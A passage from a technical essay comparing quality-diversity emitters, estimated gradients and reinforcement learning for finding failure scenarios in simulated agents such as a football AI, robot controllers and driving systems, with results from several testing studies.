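A tester could also leave the defender unchanged and search for starting positions from which the football attacker plays badly. The solution is then a short list of coordinates instead of a network with 20,000 weights. This changes most of the arguments about gradients, because a fixed scenario takes no actions during the run.

### Why a critic can't improve a fixed scenario

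PGA-ME's gradient depends on how an agent's actions change with its weights, but a fixed scenario takes no actions. A critic trained on the tested agent's actions might learn that the attacker should have passed earlier, but that wouldn't help the tester decide where to move the starting positions.

A tester could try to get round this by treating the whole scenario as one action in a one-step episode. The "policy" draws settings θ + σε from a Gaussian centred on θ, and the reward is the run's objective. A policy gradient weights ∇ log π by the reward, and for this Gaussian ∇ log π is ε/σ. Averaging the product over many runs gives the evolution-strategy estimator again. A fixed scenario therefore has a policy gradient, but it contains no information from individual time steps. A critic for the single action would be a network that predicts the outcome from the settings, which is a learned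 surrogate of the simulator. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) used the gradient of such a surrogate to guide mutations.

### Two hundred runs for ten settings

Suppose a robot-arm scenario has ten settings and the tester can run 200 simulations. A plain emitter such as CMA-MAE can test 200 candidates, for example in five batches of 40, adapting its distribution after each batch. CMA-MEGA (ES) would run 100 perturbed copies of one scenario, in 50 mirrored pairs, and then test that scenario and 99 branches.

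With 50 pairs and ten settings, the estimated gradient has an expected cosine of √(50/60), or about 0.91, with the true gradient, compared with 0.05 for a network with 20,000 weights. But half of the runs evaluate the copies, so the branches have to improve the archive twice as often as the emitter's candidates to produce as many improvements from the same number of runs. The success rates in this table are invented.

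| Plan | Runs for the gradient | Other candidates | Success rate | Improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain emitter | 0 | 200 | 15% | 30 |
| Perturbed copies, then discard them | 100 | 100 | 25% | 25 |
| Perturbed copies, also offered to the archive | 100 | 100 | 25%, and 8% for copies | 33 |
| One setting at a time | 20 | 180 | 25% | 45 |

The last plan moves each of the ten settings slightly up and slightly down. This takes only 20 runs and gives a nearly exact gradient if the simulator is smooth and deterministic. 100 random copies are too many for ten settings. The estimate of 45 improvements is optimistic because 180 branches from one scenario would start to compete for the same cells.

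The branches may also be no better than the emitter's candidates. The emitter's covariance matrix has only 55 distinct entries, so it can adapt quickly, and the emitter can search in all ten directions. With two measures, the branches from one scenario can move along only three directions. If the robot times out in every perturbed copy, all the scores are equal and the gradient of the objective contains no information. Nikolaidis gives timeouts as an example of failures that all have the same objective value, a case in which CMA-MAE's rising thresholds help.

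In a scenario search, a tester can often compute the gradients of the measures without running the simulator. For example, the distance between two bottles depends only on their coordinates, so the tester can differentiate it by hand, or place the bottles at the distance that an empty archive cell requires. Only measures that depend on what happens during the run, such as how rational the user appeared, need simulation.

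### What plain emitters have found

The main studies of scenario search compare plain emitters with random sampling and other gradient-free methods. These comparisons show that emitters work, but not that they work better than an estimated gradient would.

MADRID, the football search, used CMA-ME with four emitters. Each scenario had 42 numbers, the coordinates of 20 players and the ball, and play lasted 128 time steps. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* defines the objective by comparing two matches from the same start:

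regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

V is 1 if the first team scores, −1 if the second team scores and 0 if neither does. If a reference team scores against TiZero from a position where TiZero can't score against a copy of itself, the regret is 1. The search averaged the regret over four repeats. It used 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three built-in bots as reference teams, with 160 cells for each team and 8,160 in total.

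Random starting positions gave an average regret slightly below zero because TiZero is normally stronger than the reference teams. A "targeted" baseline kept an archive but filled it only with new random positions. It kept up with MADRID at first and then fell behind, so building on scenarios in the archive helped. By the end of the search, the reference teams scored against TiZero in about 70% of MADRID's scenarios.

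The scenarios also revealed specific mistakes. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot from narrow angles and sometimes scored own goals. Its players always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so an opponent who ran slowly with the ball could get past three defenders.

Each run took about 8.5 days. The archive kept the scenarios with the highest average over only four noisy repeats, so some probably got in by luck. With 42 settings and without noise, an evolution-strategy gradient estimated from 50 pairs would have an expected cosine similarity of about 0.74 with the true gradient. But the regret changes only when a goal appears or disappears, so many small changes in position would not affect it.

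The advantage over random sampling depends heavily on the task. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) tested three agents with MAP-Elites and with novelty search, which ignores the objective and looks only for new behaviour. They also used MDPFuzz, a testing tool that favours scenarios leading to unfamiliar sequences of states. They ran 5,000 tests per method for each of ten random seeds. The table shows how many more or fewer failures each method found than random testing.

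| Agent | Settings | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 2 numbers for the initial force | up to +206% | up to +152% | about equal |
| Two-legged walker | 15 obstacles, four types | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Taxi on a grid | starting positions and destination | up to +12% | −23% | −27% |

The lunar lander has so few settings that 5,000 tests could cover a regular grid of about 70 by 70 values, so a simple sweep might also do well. The walker has more than a billion possible courses, but its settings are discrete. There is no small step from a pit to a stump, so an ordinary gradient has no meaning. MAP-Elites avoids this problem by swapping one obstacle for another.

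Finding more failures did not always mean finding more varied ones. On the lunar lander, MAP-Elites filled 189% more cells with failures than random testing did, but there was no significant difference on the other two agents. Even on the lander, the final states of the failures were up to 30% less spread out than those from random testing. The measures described the lander's first contact with the ground, and Mazouni and colleagues think it touched down in many different places but then often crashed into the same edge of the landscape.

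The choice of measures also affected how many failures each method found. With four different pairs of measures for the walker, novelty search found from about 20% fewer failures than random testing to 90% more. MAP-Elites varied less, finding 11.5% to 30% more. These experiments fixed all randomness in the simulator, so they don't show how well the methods work with noise.

In their tests of robot controllers, Zhao and colleagues derived the measures from activity inside the controller's network instead of choosing them by hand. They recorded this activity at the start of each run and compressed it to two numbers, which together captured about half of the variation. The simulator could remain a black box, but they needed access to the controller's network.

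They also changed the objective to avoid impossible scenes. A scene scored 0 if the robot failed in all four runs, so the best possible score was three failures out of four. This change was needed because the robots failed consistently in most scenes when settings were sampled uniformly from the full range. After 3,200 runs, uniform sampling had found no scenes with both successes and failures for the controller π₀-FAST, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π₀.₅.

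Zhao and colleagues tested whether varied failures were useful by retraining each controller on its own successful runs in the scenes each search found. The table shows the average success rate over the standard tasks and new scenes from all three searches. The random search sampled scenes close to the standard ones.

| Controller | Before retraining | Random search | CMA-ES | Quality-diversity search |
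|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀-FAST | 52.2% | 49.4% | 45.5% | 56.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.4% | 70.1% | 64.8% | 79.2% |
| π₀.₅ | 67.2% | 68.7% | 79.1% | 80.9% |

The quality-diversity scenes gave the best average for every controller, although the lead over CMA-ES was small for π₀.₅. Success on the standard tasks fell slightly after retraining.

This would be a good setting for testing measure gradients. The measures come from the first moment of a run, so a tester could estimate their gradients by starting each perturbed scene and stopping immediately, although the objective would still need full runs. Zhao and colleagues did not try this approach.

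### Disturbances at every time step

The case for reinforcement learning is much stronger if the tester can change the scenario during the run. In adaptive stress testing, a search agent chooses disturbances at each time step, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next movement. The scenario is then a policy, like the adversarial agents in football or driving. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the search agent as an adversary.

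*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns aircraft of possible collisions. The goal was to find the most likely path to a near collision, because a strange enough sequence of events can make almost any system fail.

Suppose two paths lead to a failure, each with three disturbances. On one path, the disturbances have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, which multiply to 0.01. On the other, each has a probability of 0.3, which gives 0.027, so this path is more likely. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities gives the same ranking, with totals of −4.6 and −3.6. Each total is a sum of one reward per step, which is the form reinforcement learning needs. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), a run that ends without a failure gets a penalty equal to the distance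 by which it missed, so the search can also learn from near misses.

Lee and colleagues argue that scoring only whole runs ignores their sequential structure. With five possible disturbances at each of 40 steps, there are about 9 × 10²⁷ sequences. A method that can identify a promising beginning doesn't have to find it again in every run.

This is an argument for learning from individual steps, which doesn't require a policy gradient. Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible sequences and devotes more runs to the promising branches. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) lists the policy-gradient method TRPO as an alternative. Both methods can work when the simulator's internal state is hidden. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) points out that the list of past disturbances is enough to identify the current state if the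 disturbances determine everything random in the simulator.

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure, so a tester who wants many kinds of failure would still need an archive or some other source of variety. The tester could also choose the whole sequence of disturbances before the run. With two disturbances at each of 100 steps, the scenario would have 200 settings, which a plain emitter can search, but the sequence couldn't react to the tested agent.

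In *MARL-OT*, Liang and Zheng (2025) argue that genetic searches struggle to produce such sequences for several cars at once. Their method uses reinforcement learning to control the cars around the tested one, and it raised the rate of safety violations by up to 136.2% over an earlier technique. But the learned policies only try to surround the tested car, and hand-written manoeuvres such as cutting in and braking then take over. The gain may come as much from these manoeuvres as from the learning.

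### A replication that removed the advantage

One widely cited result for reinforcement learning did not hold up in a fair comparison. In 2023, Haq and colleagues reported that their method MORLOT found more safety violations by a driving program than random testing did. Both methods changed the weather and the movements of another car and a pedestrian during each run. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the experiment on the same three routes, with 20 four-hour runs of each method per route.

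The original code detected collisions differently for the two methods. MORLOT could use the simulator's collision sensors, while random testing relied on calculated distances, which often stayed just above the threshold when the cars touched. The table shows the average number of violations per four-hour run.

| Route | MORLOT | Random, distances only | Random, with sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 1.70 | 6.20 |
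| Left turn | 16.35 | 5.50 | 15.35 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 1.10 | 5.30 |

Once random testing had the sensors, the two methods found about the same number of violations and did not differ significantly in how many of the six safety requirements they broke.

MORLOT learned very little. Its table of action values had a separate row for every exact combination of 19 mostly continuous state variables, so it almost never encountered the same state twice. It also tended to spend the rest of its time on a requirement that was nearly impossible to break, because getting close earned a high reward.

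Giamattei and colleagues then replaced the table with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that can apply what it learns in one state to similar states. They gave it a single goal, to make the tested car hit the vehicle in front. The DQN caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight and right-turn routes, and both differences were significant. It caused significantly fewer collisions than random testing on the left-turn route.

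The reward explains the poor result on the left turn. At each step, the agent earned 1 divided by the distance between the cars, plus a million points for a collision. It learned to steer the cars closer together, which rarely led to a collision on this route. Under random testing, the vehicle in front mostly went straight and hit an obstacle at the start of the curve, where it blocked the tested car's path.

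DQN learns the value of each action, much as a critic does, and picks the best, but it doesn't compute a policy gradient. Its success therefore gives some support for critics but none for PPO or evolution strategies. The comparison also used random testing as its baseline, which is much weaker than a plain emitter, and counted collisions rather than kinds of collision. On the two routes where DQN beat random testing, it mainly learned to drive the other car into obstacles on the right, leaving the car's rear in the tested car's lane.

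### Combining step-by-step control with a scenario search

In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and reactive behaviour more directly. They tested two driving programs on a simulated two-lane highway with one adversarial car, which could change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on. They counted only valid failures, in which the adversarial car left the tested car enough room to react. Each method had the same budget and ran at least ten times.

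A genetic search that fixed the whole sequence of actions in advance beat both random actions and an earlier reinforcement learning method that rewarded every collision. But a DQN agent rewarded for valid failures beat the genetic search on both driving programs, so reacting to the tested car helped only with that reward. Humeniuk and colleagues also tried PPO and SAC, but DQN consistently gave the best results, so these results again don't support policy gradients.

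The best method used three quarters of the budget to train the DQN agent and recorded the actions that caused failures. A genetic search then replayed those actions from different starting conditions, varying 11 settings that included positions, speeds, lanes and which recording to replay. This method found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the DQN agent alone. Training the agent and searching the starting conditions at the same time was less reliable.

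The resulting failures, about 200 for each driving program, fell into roughly 12 patterns. Choosing the starting conditions at random revealed almost as many patterns as the genetic search, and the difference was not significant. Most of the new variety seems to have come from varying the starting conditions rather than from how they were chosen.

### Matching the method to the scenario

For up to a few dozen continuous settings, a plain emitter such as CMA-MAE is the natural first choice. A full covariance matrix is practical at that size, and every simulator run tests a candidate rather than helping to estimate a gradient. An estimated gradient may still be worth trying if the objective is smooth and the simulator has little noise, preferably one estimated by changing one setting at a time.

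Estimated gradients could become more useful when a scenario has thousands of settings, such as the height of the ground at every point. Nikolaidis expects them to help with complex scenarios because the search then adapts only one coefficient per gradient, however many settings there are. But with 1,000 settings, a gradient estimated from 50 mirrored pairs has an expected cosine of only 0.22 with the true gradient. A tester could first try sep-CMA-MAE, which also avoids the full covariance matrix and uses no simulator runs to estimate gradients.

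MAP-Elites or a genetic search works better for discrete choices. If a scenario stores the lane as a rounded number, a small perturbation will usually leave the car in the same lane, and the estimated gradient won't reflect the effect of changing it. When there are only a few such choices, the tester can run a separate emitter for each combination to search the continuous settings.

The time each run takes matters most when the budget is small. If a run takes ten minutes, 100 perturbed copies take almost 17 hours on one simulator, and the gradient applies to only one scenario. On a simulator that runs thousands of episodes at once, the same copies take very little time. Repeated runs change the calculation slightly, since a candidate may need four runs for a usable failure rate, but a gradient estimate averages over all its copies and so can use one run for each.

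Reinforcement learning is worthwhile when the tester can control disturbances during the run, the tested agent's reactions matter, and the simulator gives a useful reward before the first failure. If the disturbances don't need to react, a plain emitter can search the whole sequence as a longer scenario. When both the starting conditions and the reactions matter, it is sensible to train the reactive behaviour first and then search for other starting conditions in which that behaviour still causes failures, as Humeniuk and colleagues did.
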